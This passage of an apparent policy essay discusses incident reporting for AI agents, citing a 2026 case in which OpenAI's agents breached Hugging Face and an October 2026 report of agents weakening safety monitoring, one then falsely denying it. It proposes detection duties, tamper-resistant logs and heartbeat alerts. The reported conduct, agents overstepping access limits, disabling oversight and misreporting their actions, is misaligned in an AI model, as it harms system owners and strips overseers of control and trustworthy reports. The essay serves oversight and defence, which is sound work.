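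A refused borrower gets a letter, but the owner of a breached computer system may not know about the breach. The organisation running the agent therefore has to notice the breach and tell the owner, and either step can fail. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, and the company did not know until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

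Some reporting deadlines, including those in the EU's AI Act, run from the moment a company becomes aware of an incident. A company with poor monitoring can therefore take months to notice a breach and still report it on time. Deadlines for incidents involving agents would work better if companies also had a duty to detect certain events, such as an agent gaining access to a system outside its permitted list. Software could alert a named person, who would warn the system's owner straight away and send the details later.

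The affected organisation also needs enough information to check the company's account. When OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records, that finding is only as reliable as the logs it searched. The portal's owner may hold separate access records, and comparing both sets would be more convincing than relying on either alone. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what happened. Their 91-page report was a useful check, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so the company's own report gave a fuller account of what came before and after.

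### When an agent weakens its own monitoring

In October 2026, ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

An organisation should treat an agent's account of its own work as a claim to check. Incident reports should rely on logs that the agent had no power to edit or switch off. Even a hash chain, which makes changes to a log detectable, can't recover events that the system never recorded. To expose such gaps, the monitoring software can send a signal every minute to a separate system that alerts a person as soon as the signals stop. The agent should then lose its access until that person has found out why.
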